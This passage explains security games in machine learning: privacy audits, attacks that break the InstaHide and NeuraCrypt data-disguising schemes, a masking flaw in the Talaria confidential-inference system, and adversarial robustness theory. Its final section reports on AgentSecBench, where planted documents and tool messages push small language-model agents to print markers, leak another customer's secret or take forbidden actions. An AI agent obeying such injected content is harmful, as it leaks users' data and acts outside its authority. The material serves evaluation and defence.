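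An attack's most confident answers are much more informative here than its average advantage. The likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 had a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If δ is close to 0 and sampling error is ignored, this implies an ε of at least ln 84, or about 4.4. The same attack's overall advantage of 0.28 implies only that ε is at least about 0.57. Carlini and colleagues trained these classifiers without differential privacy, so there was no claimed ε to refute.

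Under differential privacy with a δ below 0.01, no attacker can recognise 1% of members without making any false positives, however large ε is.

The second inequality means that an attack can also show a large ε by confidently identifying non-members. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that two attacks can support the same estimate of ε even though only one of them can confidently identify any members.

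An auditor also has to allow for luck, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives a cautious version of the formulas, with the lowest plausible values of TPR and TNR and the highest plausible values of FPR and FNR. The number of trials then limits the result. Suppose an attacker correctly classifies 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The true false positive rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, so the audit can't show that ε is more than about 5.8, even if the classifier provides no privacy.

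Auditors usually plant artificial records, called *canaries*, that are easy to detect if the classifier has memorised them. In a classic audit, they train many classifiers with and without a canary. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a method that plants many canaries in a single training run, so the audit takes little more computation than training the model once. A coin flip decides whether each canary goes in, and the attacker guesses the results. When δ is 0, the number of correct guesses can't tend to exceed the number of heads from flipping a coin once per guess, if that coin lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) explains. If an attacker gets 600 out of 1,000 right, the auditor can reject any ε below about 0.3 with 95% confidence.

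*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) compares classic audits with audits in one run. Both give valid lower bounds on the true ε. With suitable training sets and enough repetitions, a classic audit can get as close to ε as desired, but an audit in one run apparently can't always do so.

An audit's lower bound on ε can be far below the proved ε. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an early one-run procedure with specially designed canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.39 for one set of classifiers with a proved ε of 8, and 0.10 when the proved ε was 1. A newer procedure gave bounds several times higher. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) used the newer procedure on CIFAR-10, and at an ε of 1 all the lower bounds were still close to zero and varied a lot between runs.

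A low result might mean that the proof is too pessimistic or that the attack is too weak, and the auditor can't tell which from the audit alone. A result above the claimed ε means that the proof or the software contains an error, unless the auditor was unlucky or made a mistake.

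## Can training data be disguised so that a classifier learns from it and an attacker does not?

A hospital may want other people to train a classifier on its X-rays without seeing them. In one proposal, called *instance encoding*, the hospital publishes a disguised version of each X-ray with its label. Anyone can run an ordinary training program on the disguised images, or encodings. The program needs no privacy features, because a classifier trained only on the encodings cannot reveal more about the X-rays than the encodings do. The disguise resembles encryption, except that the trainer learns from the encodings without anyone decrypting them.

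InstaHide disguises training images by mixing them with others. Its strongest version adds two private images and four from a large public collection pixel by pixel, with random weights, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The published label gives the classes of the two private images and their weights. *InstaHide* (2020) argues that an eavesdropper with limited computing power would have to break this "encryption" to learn much about an image, and that breaking it is difficult.

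NeuraCrypt, from 2021, uses a neural network with random weights as a secret key. A hospital creates the network and never publishes it. The hospital cuts each X-ray into patches, runs every patch through the network, mixes in a code for the patch's position, and publishes the outputs in a random order.

### What must an encoding preserve?

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) defined a game for schemes that disguise training data. The game closely follows the chosen-plaintext game.

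1. The adversary picks a labelling rule, such as "cat or dog", a set of shared records, and two further records, x₀ and x₁, which have the same label.
2. The challenger flips a coin to get b, adds x_b to the shared records, labels them all by the rule, and encodes the result.
3. The adversary sees the encoded data and guesses b.

The two records must have the same label because different labels could reveal the answer. The paper defines advantage as p − ½, but its proofs bound the gap between two probabilities, so the figures below are already on the scale 2p − 1.

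A useful encoding must preserve enough information for a classifier to learn the labelling rule. As in the cats-and-dogs example for differential privacy, a distinguisher can train a classifier on the encodings and test it on fresh photographs to find out whether somebody reversed all the labels. With enough test photographs, this works almost every time, even if such classifiers are right only 51% of the time.

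The earlier argument then reversed one label at a time. Here, both data sets in the game must follow the same rule, so Carlini and colleagues built a chain with two intermediate stages, using a second rule such as "indoors or outdoors".

| Stage | Photographs labelled 1 | Photographs labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cats | Dogs |
| 2 | Indoor cats | Outdoor dogs |
| 3 | Indoor dogs | Outdoor cats |
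| 4 | Dogs | Cats |

Between stages 1 and 2, every label follows the rule "cats are 1". Between stages 2 and 3 the rule is "indoors is 1", and between stages 3 and 4 it is "dogs are 1". The distinguisher's advantage between stages 1 and 4 is about 0.99, so it must be at least 0.33 between some pair of neighbouring stages. If the n photographs are replaced one at a time, each with another that has the same label, some single replacement must give an advantage of at least 0.33/n. With 10,000 photographs, that is 0.000033.

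This rules out a negligible advantage, but an advantage of that size may do little harm. Carlini and colleagues get a much larger one by also assuming that a classifier trained on encodings can label new encodings, and that the same kind of encoding suits learning many unrelated rules. The attacker encodes its own photographs and trains one classifier per rule. It then runs all the classifiers on the encoding it has to judge and compares their answers with the true answers for x₀. Each answer gives only a little information about the photograph, but many answers together almost identify it.

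The advantage of this attack is at least 0.99 − ε/γ, where ε is the classifiers' error rate on encodings. The value of γ is chosen so that, for any given list of answers, a random photograph's labels have a 99% chance of differing from the list on at least a fraction γ of the rules. With 1,000 independent rules that each split photographs evenly, γ can be 0.45, so an error rate of 5% gives an advantage of at least 0.88. Encodings that mix two images might allow only 75% accuracy, because the images often have different labels, but the advantage would still be at least 0.43.

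An encoding made for a single task can avoid this attack. In the extreme case, it replaces each photograph with the word "cat" or "dog", which hides everything except the label and allows perfect accuracy. But whoever runs that encoder can already label photographs, so they don't need to train a classifier.

Carlini and colleagues proved a more general version of this point. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the encodings in each class correctly. To label a new photograph, one can encode it many times and take a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the vote is right for at least 95% of photographs, the encoder and the classifier together form a labeller with that accuracy. If not, there are photographs that the classifier gets wrong in about half of their encodings, and others with the same label that it usually gets right. An adversary can use this difference to tell the two kinds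 of photograph apart with an advantage of at least 0.35. So when nobody knows how to label photographs with 95% accuracy, an encoding that allows 90% accuracy must leak information about them.

These results don't rule out every scheme. Differentially private encodings are compatible with the 1/n bound, although they reduce accuracy. The attack with many rules requires the attacker to encode its own photographs, which a secret key may prevent. The theorems also don't cover attempts to reconstruct whole images, so a scheme that loses the distinguishing game might still prevent reconstruction. InstaHide and NeuraCrypt both set public challenges, which tested more damaging attacks than distinguishing two records.

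### The InstaHide challenge

InstaHide's designers published 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images and invited people to recover the originals. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical versions of all 100.

The attack on InstaHide first takes the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips. A neural network then predicts whether two encodings share a private image. Its 91% accuracy was enough to group the encodings by image and solve for the image behind each group. The scoreboard on the designers' *InstaHide Challenge* page lists a December 2020 version that took two hours on a GPU and two hours on a CPU, after ten hours of preparation.

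A separate attack on the random-number generator, also listed on the scoreboard, took 120 processor hours. The designers fairly attribute it to a bug in how they made the challenge, not to InstaHide itself, but the attack that groups encodings does not depend on that bug.

InstaHide has two settings that were supposed to work like a security parameter. One is the number of images in each mixture. Carlini and colleagues found that mixing in more images made their attack work better, because the sum of many public images looks more like simple random noise. The other is the number of encodings per image, which an owner can reduce to one. For that case, they built another attack that assumes the attacker has the public collection. In a test with three public images in each mixture, this attack identified all three in 69% of cases and could then subtract them to leave a near-perfect copy of the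 private image.

*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that varying the private images before mixing them defeats the original attack, and it presents a new attack that works despite the variation.

InstaHide nevertheless won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. Carlini, in *instahide disappointingly wins bell labs prize*, complained that the designers continued to promote it as if it were effective. The repeated breaks support his view that it is not, at least for the versions attacked so far.

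### The NeuraCrypt challenges

NeuraCrypt's designers set two challenges. In Challenge 1, the attacker gets a set of original X-rays and their encodings in shuffled order, and has to match them. A random guesser would match one pair on average, however large the set. Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched all 14,643 X-rays in under six hours on one machine (*NeuraCrypt is not private*, 2021).

The attackers started with a weak test for whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together, which was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the evidence from all the patches in an image gave a test that was about 98% accurate. That still recovered only about 2% of the matches, because each X-ray has thousands of wrong partners and only one right one. The attackers used these matches to work out how NeuraCrypt had shuffled the patches, which raised the share to about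 50% and then to 100%. With enough matched pairs, they could also reconstruct the secret network, which would help them attack X-rays the hospital later encoded with it. Cryptographers often abandon a scheme at the first sign of a small advantage because attackers can build on it, as they did here.

The designers replied that Challenge 1 was only a preliminary step, since an attacker who already had every original X-ray would have no reason to attack. In Challenge 2, which they consider realistic, the attacker has the encodings and other public X-rays but not the originals. The attacker tries to recover the secret network or the original data. This challenge was still unsolved when they replied in August 2021.

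Carlini and colleagues answered that a patient could easily get a copy of her own scan and so have at least one original. They also argued that some schemes would pass Challenge 2 even though they gave the images away. The designers disputed this, saying that recovering the images would count as a solution. The encryption game lets the adversary know both candidate messages, so a scheme that fails when the attacker knows the candidates does not offer the secrecy that game defines, although the designers are right that attackers rarely have the whole data set. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack needed some originals, but warned that a hospital cannot take back published encodings if somebody finds a better attack ten years later.

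The designers had also described an ideal encoding, which NeuraCrypt was meant to approximate. The ideal encoding replaces each image with another of the same class, using a secret random rearrangement of all possible images in that class. An adversary has an advantage of exactly 0 against it, even if it can ask for the encoding of every image except the two candidates.

Disguising training data is difficult because the encoder must be able to determine the class of every possible image. Carlini and colleagues considered encoders that hide everything about an image except its class and whose outputs are themselves images of that class. They proved that anyone able to run such an encoder could extract an almost perfect classifier from it, given one labelled example of each class and a learning method that does even modestly better than chance on the encodings. An image's encodings, over all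 keys, depend only on its class, so they can be used to match the image to the labelled example of the same class. NeuraCrypt's outputs aren't images, so the theorem does not prove that every neural encoder must fail.

Later work on encoded data, *PEOPL* (2023), measures privacy by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty an eavesdropper still has about which encoder the owner chose. One of its proofs uses an example with four possible records, two labelled + and two labelled −. If the owner picks at random from four encoders that swap records only within a class, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the choice, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Adding a fifth encoder, which swaps the two classes, reduces the average to 1.6 bits, because the published labels reveal that encoder whenever the owner picks it. Having more possible encoders can therefore reduce privacy. The average also doesn't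 show that the eavesdropper can identify the encoder with certainty one time in five, so a guarantee stated in entropy isn't equivalent to a negligible advantage.

### Keeping the result encrypted

With *homomorphic encryption*, a server can compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them. The 1984 scheme of Goldwasser and Micali allows this in a limited way. In the toy version with n = 21, 17 and 20 are both encryptions of 1. Their product modulo 21 is 4, an encryption of 0. Multiplying ciphertexts adds the hidden bits, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. A neural network needs multiplication as well as addition. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic scheme, which supports both.

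To use a classifier in this way, a client encrypts an X-ray with its own public key. The server runs the classifier on the ciphertext and gets an encrypted prediction, which only the client can decrypt. The original guessing game applies unchanged, because the server sees only ciphertexts and what it computes from them. If the server could tell two X-rays apart, it could break the encryption.

If the training data are encrypted homomorphically, a server can train a classifier but cannot read its weights or predictions. The impossibility results for encodings don't apply here, because the distinguisher in those proofs has to read the predictions of the classifier it trains. With published encodings, anyone can combine one hospital's data with invented records, train as many classifiers as they like, and read their predictions.

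This protection ends when somebody decrypts the result. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between hiding data during the computation and limiting what the output reveals. In their example, a protocol that outputs everyone's training data would still satisfy the first requirement, because that requirement only forbids revealing more than the output does. A client that decrypts predictions has black-box access to the server's classifier, so it can run membership attacks on the server's training data. The owner needs differential privacy or a similar method to limit these attacks.

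Encryption also doesn't ensure that the server runs the agreed classifier. No homomorphic scheme can be secure in the chosen-ciphertext game, for the same reason that the 1984 scheme is not.

### Which two distributions does Talaria compare?

Homomorphic encryption takes so much computation that some designers rely partly on secure hardware instead. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present Talaria, a system for sending confidential prompts to a language model in the cloud. They claim that it satisfies computational indistinguishability.

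The client's prompt goes to a confidential virtual machine, a part of the cloud computer whose memory the provider cannot read. This machine turns the prompt into embeddings, rows of numbers that represent its tokens. The provider's graphics processors do the heavy computation. To hide a table of embeddings E, the machine adds a random mask M and sends them E + M. The processors multiply this by the model's weights W and return EW + MW. The machine then subtracts MW to get exactly EW.

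In the game, the adversary is the cloud provider, who knows all the public information and tries to distinguish E₁ + M from E₂ + M, the masked versions of two inputs. Huang and colleagues call the system private if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage. The security parameter is the length of the mask generator's secret seed.

Even if true, this claim covers only what the provider learns from the masked numbers. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider follows the protocol and that the secure hardware doesn't leak. The game also doesn't limit what the model's responses reveal to the client about the training data. The weights are protected separately, which relies on the client's machine having too few equations to solve for them.

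The claim itself also has a problem, because the masks cannot vary in every direction. The confidential machine needs MW but does not have W, so before any prompts arrive, it sends the processors a public table with m rows of d numbers, where d is the length of an embedding, and gets back the table multiplied by W. It later builds each mask by multiplying the table's rows by secret random numbers and adding them up. Since m is smaller than d, there are too few rows to cover every direction.

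For example, suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the public table were the single row (1, 2). Every mask would have the form (r, 2r) for some secret number r. For the embedding (3, 5), the provider would see (3 + r, 5 + 2r). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 1, whatever r is. For the embedding (4, 4), the same calculation gives 4. The provider could therefore tell the two embeddings apart with an advantage of 1, no matter how long the seed is.

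Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix against masks confined to a publicly known space of fewer dimensions, for this reason, but the construction they describe appears to use such masks. Making m equal to d could fix the masks, but it would give the client's machine enough equations to calculate the weights. The paper's other theorem, a limit on adversaries with unlimited computing time, doesn't help because it assumes an independent random mask for each number.

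Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, exploited a similar weakness in other systems that combine secure hardware with ordinary processors. Those systems built their masks or hidden checks from a small fixed set of vectors, because calculating the effect of fresh noise inside the secure hardware would take too much work. The vectors were secret, but an attacker could use repeated observations to work out the space they spanned. On a language model with 8 billion weights, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer in about six minutes. They targeted the model's weights and the checks against tampering, whereas in Talaria the clients' prompts are at risk and the vectors are public from the start.

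Huang and colleagues' experiments do not show that the adversary's advantage in the distinguishing game is small. The strongest of three known attacks reconstructed over 97% of prompt tokens without protection and an average of 1.34% with Talaria. But reconstruction is a search game, and none of the three attacks, as the paper describes them, first cancels the mask as in the example above. The low figure is evidence only that Talaria resists those three attacks.

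## Why is fooling a classifier not a matter of guessing a bit?

The attackers discussed so far wanted to learn something about the data. In *evasion*, the attacker has to produce an adversarial example for a trained classifier, so this is a search game, like forging a digital signature. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines it as follows.

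1. The challenger draws labelled records at random and trains a classifier on them.
2. It draws one more record, x.
3. The attacker receives x and may query the classifier.
4. The attacker outputs an altered input x′. It wins if x′ is within an agreed distance of x and the classifier mislabels x′.

The game has no hidden bit to guess. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins whenever the classifier already misclassifies x, so the natural baseline is the classifier's ordinary error rate. As with forgery, the scale 2p − 1 would be misleading, because an attack that raised the error rate from 5% to 50% would score 0.

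### How well does the search work?

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can use *projected gradient descent*. Starting from the original photograph, the attacker calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the classifier's loss, moves each pixel a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the agreed limit, and repeats. After each step, the attacker can run the classifier to check whether the label has changed.

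RobustBench, an online leaderboard, ranks classifiers by how well they withstand attacks. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists 71.1% for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues. That page tracks only a few of the leaderboard's more than 120 models, so this may not be the record.

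Under attack, the classifier is right on 71.1% of photographs and wrong on 28.9%, including those it would get wrong anyway. Cryptographers aim to limit an attacker's success rate to a figure such as 2^(−80), or about 1 in 10²⁴. An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter does better than 28.9%. If each of ten independently drawn photographs has a 28.9% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97%.

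Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. The *RobustBench* paper reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications. It therefore invites attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness.

Classifiers without a defence do much worse. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, compared published attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An attack that used only the labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the best attack prepared on other networks succeeded 93.5% of the time. The only figure for defended classifiers was an average of 68.5%, for one white-box attack. These figures are only roughly comparable because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image.

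### When does "no efficient attacker" mean anything?

If an adversarial example exists for one fixed classifier and one fixed input, then so does a short program that prints it, as described earlier. A claim that no efficient attacker can fool a classifier is therefore meaningful only if the challenger draws something at random after the attacker's program is fixed.

| What the challenger draws last | What the attacker's program may still have built in |
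|---|---|
| Nothing | An adversarial example for this classifier and input |
| The input | The weights, any secret key, and a change that works on many inputs |
| The input and the classifier's secret | Weaknesses that classifiers trained this way share, whatever the secret |

In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger randomly draws both the training data and the input. If the defender relies on a secret key, the key must also be drawn at random, because for any fixed key, some attacker has that key hardcoded.

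### A secret assignment of classes

The system by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, has such a secret, which is the random assignment of N classes to two sides in each of M two-way classifiers. With 10 classes and 1,000 classifiers, this key has 10,000 bits. The system answers only if fewer than a fraction r of the classifiers disagree with the closest class's pattern. Otherwise it abstains, and the attack fails.

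The security assumption concerns a single random classifier. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a deer to pass as a frog, and consider only classifiers that put deer and frogs on opposite sides. The attacker must choose a change to the photograph before the designer assigns the other classes to sides, and cannot query the classifier. Let δ be the probability that the change fails to move the classifier's answer to the frog side. The assumption is that for every allowed change and every positive c, δ exceeds 1/N^c once N is large enough.

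The step from one classifier to the whole system takes a short calculation.

1. In half the classifiers, on average, deer and frogs are on the same side, so the attacker may need to change nothing.
2. In the other half, the change fails with probability at least δ. Each classifier therefore disagrees with the frog pattern with probability at least δ/2.
3. The attacker should expect at least Mδ/2 disagreements but needs fewer than Mr. If r is below δ/2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent results strays from its average, bounds the chance of this by

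exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With M = 1,000, δ = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the attacker should expect 100 disagreements and needs fewer than 50. The chance of that is at most e^(−5), or 0.7%. Doubling the number of classifiers lowers this bound to 0.005%. The reduction uses the same argument in reverse. If an attack beat the bound, it would supply a change that fools single classifiers more often than the assumption allows.

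The formula covers one target class. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has nine targets when there are ten classes. Shi and colleagues mention this factor in their proof but omit it from the final bound. Restoring it would raise the bound from 0.7% to about 6%. The omission matters little in this example because Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound here. An exact calculation puts the chance for one target below 1 in 10 million.

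The theorem covers queries only if the attacker fixes them all in advance. The attacker learns something about one hidden classifier from an answer only when that classifier's vote decides whether the system answers or abstains. Shi and colleagues calculate that this almost never happens. Their count appears to have a gap, because it treats the classifiers' answers as unrelated to the secret patterns, while training makes the answers follow the pattern of the right class. By the same count, the system would abstain on practically every photograph. If each classifier has a 5% chance of error on some photograph, exactly 50 of the 1,000 will be wrong about 6% of the time, which puts the system right on the borderline between answering and abstaining. The bound therefore seems secure only for an attacker who makes no queries. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that choose each query based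 on earlier answers, as some black-box attacks do, using at least 10,000 queries.

To test the assumption, Shi and colleagues trained 40 random two-way classifiers on CIFAR-10. They used two attacks on an ordinary ten-class network to alter each test photograph towards each wrong class, then counted how many of the 40 classifiers changed their answer. For most pairs of classes, the changes failed often enough on most photographs to satisfy the assumption. The exception was frogs, which many photographs could easily be altered to pass for, perhaps because a network learns to recognise frogs separately whichever classes are grouped with them.

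This is limited evidence. Only about 20 of the 40 classifiers put a given pair of classes on opposite sides, so a measured δ of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.09. The assumption covers every allowed change, but the experiment used only changes designed to fool a different kind of network. With ten classes, there are only 1,024 ways to assign them to two sides, so an attacker could train classifiers for a large share of these assignments and look for a change that fools most of those classifiers.

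In a test of the whole system, an attacker trained a small substitute network on the system's answers over ten rounds of queries, then altered photographs in a single step. Shi and colleagues report that the system resisted this attack well on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST when r was small. They warn that their method doesn't combine well with training on adversarial examples, the usual way to make a classifier robust. That training makes the two-way classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the designer has to raise r, which weakens the bound.

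### Robust classifiers that nobody can run or find

Shi and colleagues wanted computation to be hard for the attacker, but it can also be hard for the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to run. The inputs are strings of n bits, which are completely random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator with a seed of n/2 bits in the other.

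With n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 bits of any of them. A classifier that answered "generated" whenever the input was within 50 bits of some output would almost always be right, even after an attacker changed any 50 bits. But if the generator is secure, no efficient method can check whether an input is that close to an output. An efficient classifier that did noticeably better than coin-flipping would tell generated strings from random ones, which a secure generator prevents.

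One half appears again here, as the accuracy of a classifier that does no better than chance. The classifier has to guess a hidden bit, the true class, as an eavesdropper guesses which message a ciphertext contains, but the person attacking the classifier still isn't guessing anything.

In a second task, the generator has a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets its holder recognise the outputs. Bubeck and colleagues use the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which relies on the same assumption as Goldwasser and Micali's encryption and whose trapdoor is the factors of a large number. For any such number, an efficient classifier exists because a program can have the factors built in, but no efficient training algorithm can find that classifier from examples. This is the fixed-function problem from the defender's side. Bubeck and colleagues can also add to each input a number that reveals its label, which makes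 ordinary classification easy but lets an attacker spoil it by changing that number.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found that the trapdoor helps less than Bubeck and colleagues claimed. The trapdoor recognises exact outputs, so when an output has been altered, the classifier has to try undoing every possible combination of changes. For three altered bits out of 1,000, there are about 166 million combinations, and the total grows exponentially with the number of altered bits. Whether an efficient method can handle many altered bits seems to depend on open problems in number theory.

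Degwekar and colleagues avoided the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. Their task also uses a function F with a secret key k. F's one-bit output looks random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have k.

- An input of class 0 is the bit 0, followed by an encoding of x and F_k(x).
- An input of class 1 is the bit 1, followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of F_k(x).

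Here x is a fresh random string. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit, but the attacker erases that bit, so the classifier must decode the rest and compare it with F_k(x). A classifier with k built in can do this even if the attacker changes up to an eighth of the bits. A training algorithm that sees only examples can't predict F_k on a new x, so under this attack its classifier is right about half the time. Replacing F_k with a function that no efficient program can predict rules out any efficient robust classifier, although an inefficient one still exists.

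Degwekar and colleagues count a learning task as hard in this sense only if a single efficient attacker can hold every efficiently learned classifier to an accuracy of at most one half plus a negligible amount. They require the attacker to be efficient because adversarial examples that nobody can find would do no harm.

These tasks are artificial, as they put the label in one fragile place and a scrambled copy of it everywhere else. In another task from Degwekar and colleagues, the attacker adds random noise to codewords of a random code. An efficient learner can generate new examples of both classes but can't classify the noisy ones. Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural because the underlying problem arises elsewhere, but admit that this judgement is subjective.

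They also proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but is hard to learn in their strict sense. The two classes' distributions of altered inputs must then have a large total variation distance, since the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient learner can tell them apart. Such a pair of distributions yields one-way functions and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption.

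Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if ordinary image classification gave rise to public-key encryption. They suggest, optimistically, that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. The strict definition of hardness weakens this argument, because a natural task could be hard in a looser sense, for example if each classifier needed its own attacker, and the theorem would not apply to it.

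### Signed inputs

For some mathematical distributions of inputs, researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist close to almost every input. A defender can then only hope that these examples are hard to find. Garg and colleagues showed that they can be, for at least some tasks.

The construction starts from any classifier that makes few ordinary errors but has many adversarial examples. Suppose it errs on 2% of inputs, and an attacker with unlimited time could fool it on 90%. The construction attaches a short digital signature to every input. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. To fool it, an attacker has to alter the input and forge a signature for the altered version. An efficient attacker therefore wins about 2% of the time. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature, so it still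 wins 90% of the time.

Garg and colleagues create a new pair of signing keys for each input and attach the public key to it. If all inputs shared one pair, the classifier would need the public key, which it couldn't learn from examples alone. But with an attached key, an attacker could substitute its own public key and sign whatever it liked. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

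A traffic sign classifier can't reject inputs, so it has to label every one. For this case, Garg and colleagues constructed a task with two labels where the error rate is almost 0 against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. Here too, an error rate of one half means that the labels under attack are no more accurate than coin flips.

A gap between efficient and unlimited attackers provably requires that computationally hard problems exist. If the inputs are easy to generate, the gap gives a way to produce logical puzzles that almost always have solutions, but no efficient algorithm can find them.

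Garg and colleagues accept that critics may call the construction ad hoc, and they leave open whether anything similar works for photographs. They argue that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier at all. The protection also depends on limiting how much of the input an attacker can change. Since the keys are new for each input, an attacker who can replace the whole input can generate keys and sign it. In practice, attackers have no reason to respect such a limit unless larger changes would give them away.

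### What counts as a small change?

Researchers often call adversarial changes imperceptible, an informal claim of indistinguishability in which the distinguisher is a person. Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to formalize this claim with a *human-like distinguisher*, whose abilities match those of a person or of any real detection system. It takes an input and outputs 1 if it classifies the input as adversarial. They treat the usual limits on pixel changes as approximations of this distinguisher.

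Their definition compares how often the distinguisher outputs 1 on adversarial and on benign inputs. Adversarial examples are indistinguishable if the two rates are equal, and "stealthy" if the difference is at most proportional to log(n)/n, where n is the total number of inputs in both groups. This is much weaker than the similar definition for encryption. It concerns one chosen distinguisher, while the encryption game covers all efficient ones. The bound log(n)/n also shrinks more slowly than 1/n, so it is not negligible, and nobody can raise n to make attacks harder.

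Pixel limits are also odd distinguishers because they compare the altered photograph with the original. A defender usually has only the photograph that arrived, and a pixel limit doesn't establish whether the defender can recognise a crafted one.

In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, the attacker may test candidate inputs against its own approximation of the distinguisher. It then submits one, and wins if the real distinguisher does not flag it and the classifier mislabels it. The distinguisher's guess is therefore one check in a game where the attacker searches for an input. To account for errors the classifier makes without an attack, Fenaux and Kerschbaum subtract the square of its error rate on unaltered inputs from the square of the attack's success rate. The attack that succeeded 68.5% of the time on defended classifiers scored 0.314, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 40% on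 unaltered inputs.

No single measure of distance captures what people notice. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixels, but a viewer may see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) asked what happens if the defender doesn't know which measure limits the attacker. For a task they constructed, the answer depends on how much the classifier can store.

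A small version of the task has three features, each an encryption of the class under a different, very long key. The distance measure lets the attacker change only one of them. A defender who knows the measure stores the key to one of the other two, decrypts it and is always right. A defender who doesn't know the measure could store all three keys and take a majority vote. If it has room for only one key, it has to choose one feature. If that is the feature the attacker can change, the attacker replaces it with an encryption of the wrong class. The classifier can't decrypt the other two, so it gives the wrong answer.

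The full version has n features, and the attacker first has to find out which ones the classifier uses. The attacker replaces the features one at a time with encryptions of the wrong class and tests how often the classifier's answers change. If a replacement makes a clear difference, the classifier must have that feature's key. This is another hybrid argument, which the attacker carries out by querying the classifier. The keys belong to a special scheme in which part of a key is useless, because otherwise a classifier could store a little of each key.

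With 10,000 features, a classifier needs only one key to resist the attack if the defender knows the distance measure before training. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, it can fool any efficient classifier that has room for fewer than about 5,000 keys. This task is as artificial as the others, and the result doesn't apply to a classifier with enough storage. Still, it shows that a classifier that is robust under one measure may not be robust under another. Experiments support this, since researchers have broken defences by changing how they measured distance.

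### Flipping a coin but scoring a violation

A game can include a random bit without being a guessing game. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads documents and proposes actions. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether the agent sees benign or hostile content. The hostile content might be a document with an instruction to print a certain marker, another customer's record with a secret code, or a tool message containing a request for a forbidden action. The attack succeeds if the marker, code or forbidden action appears in the agent's response, and nobody has to guess the result of the coin flip.

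Alpay and Alpay define the attack's advantage as the violation rate with hostile content minus the rate with benign content. This has the same form as a₁ − a₀ in the encryption game if the detector outputs 1 when the forbidden text appears. A better detector might tell the two cases apart more often without measuring harm any better. For example, an agent that replies "I ignored a suspicious instruction" reveals the result of the coin flip with certainty, even though it has done nothing wrong.

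For secrets, Alpay and Alpay also define a true guessing game, in which a distinguisher sees the response and guesses the bit. But their experiments check only for the exact code, so a response that paraphrases a secret counts as safe.

The tests used two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and eight cases each of hostile and benign content. The table gives the number of violations in the 16 runs with hostile content. The runs with benign content produced no violations.

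| Defence | Hostile instruction | Another customer's secret | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Markers telling the model which text is only data | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing secrets from other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions from tool messages | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined defences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The markers leave the hostile text in place and rely on the model to ignore it. The agents revealed the secret more often with the markers than with no defence, though the numbers are small. The combined defences deleted the forbidden text in every case before the model saw it, so a violation would have required the model to invent the same text. The zeros in the last row are therefore weak evidence of how well the models resist hostile content. Each case also used one attack fixed in advance, whereas a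 real evader would revise the attack after seeing a response.
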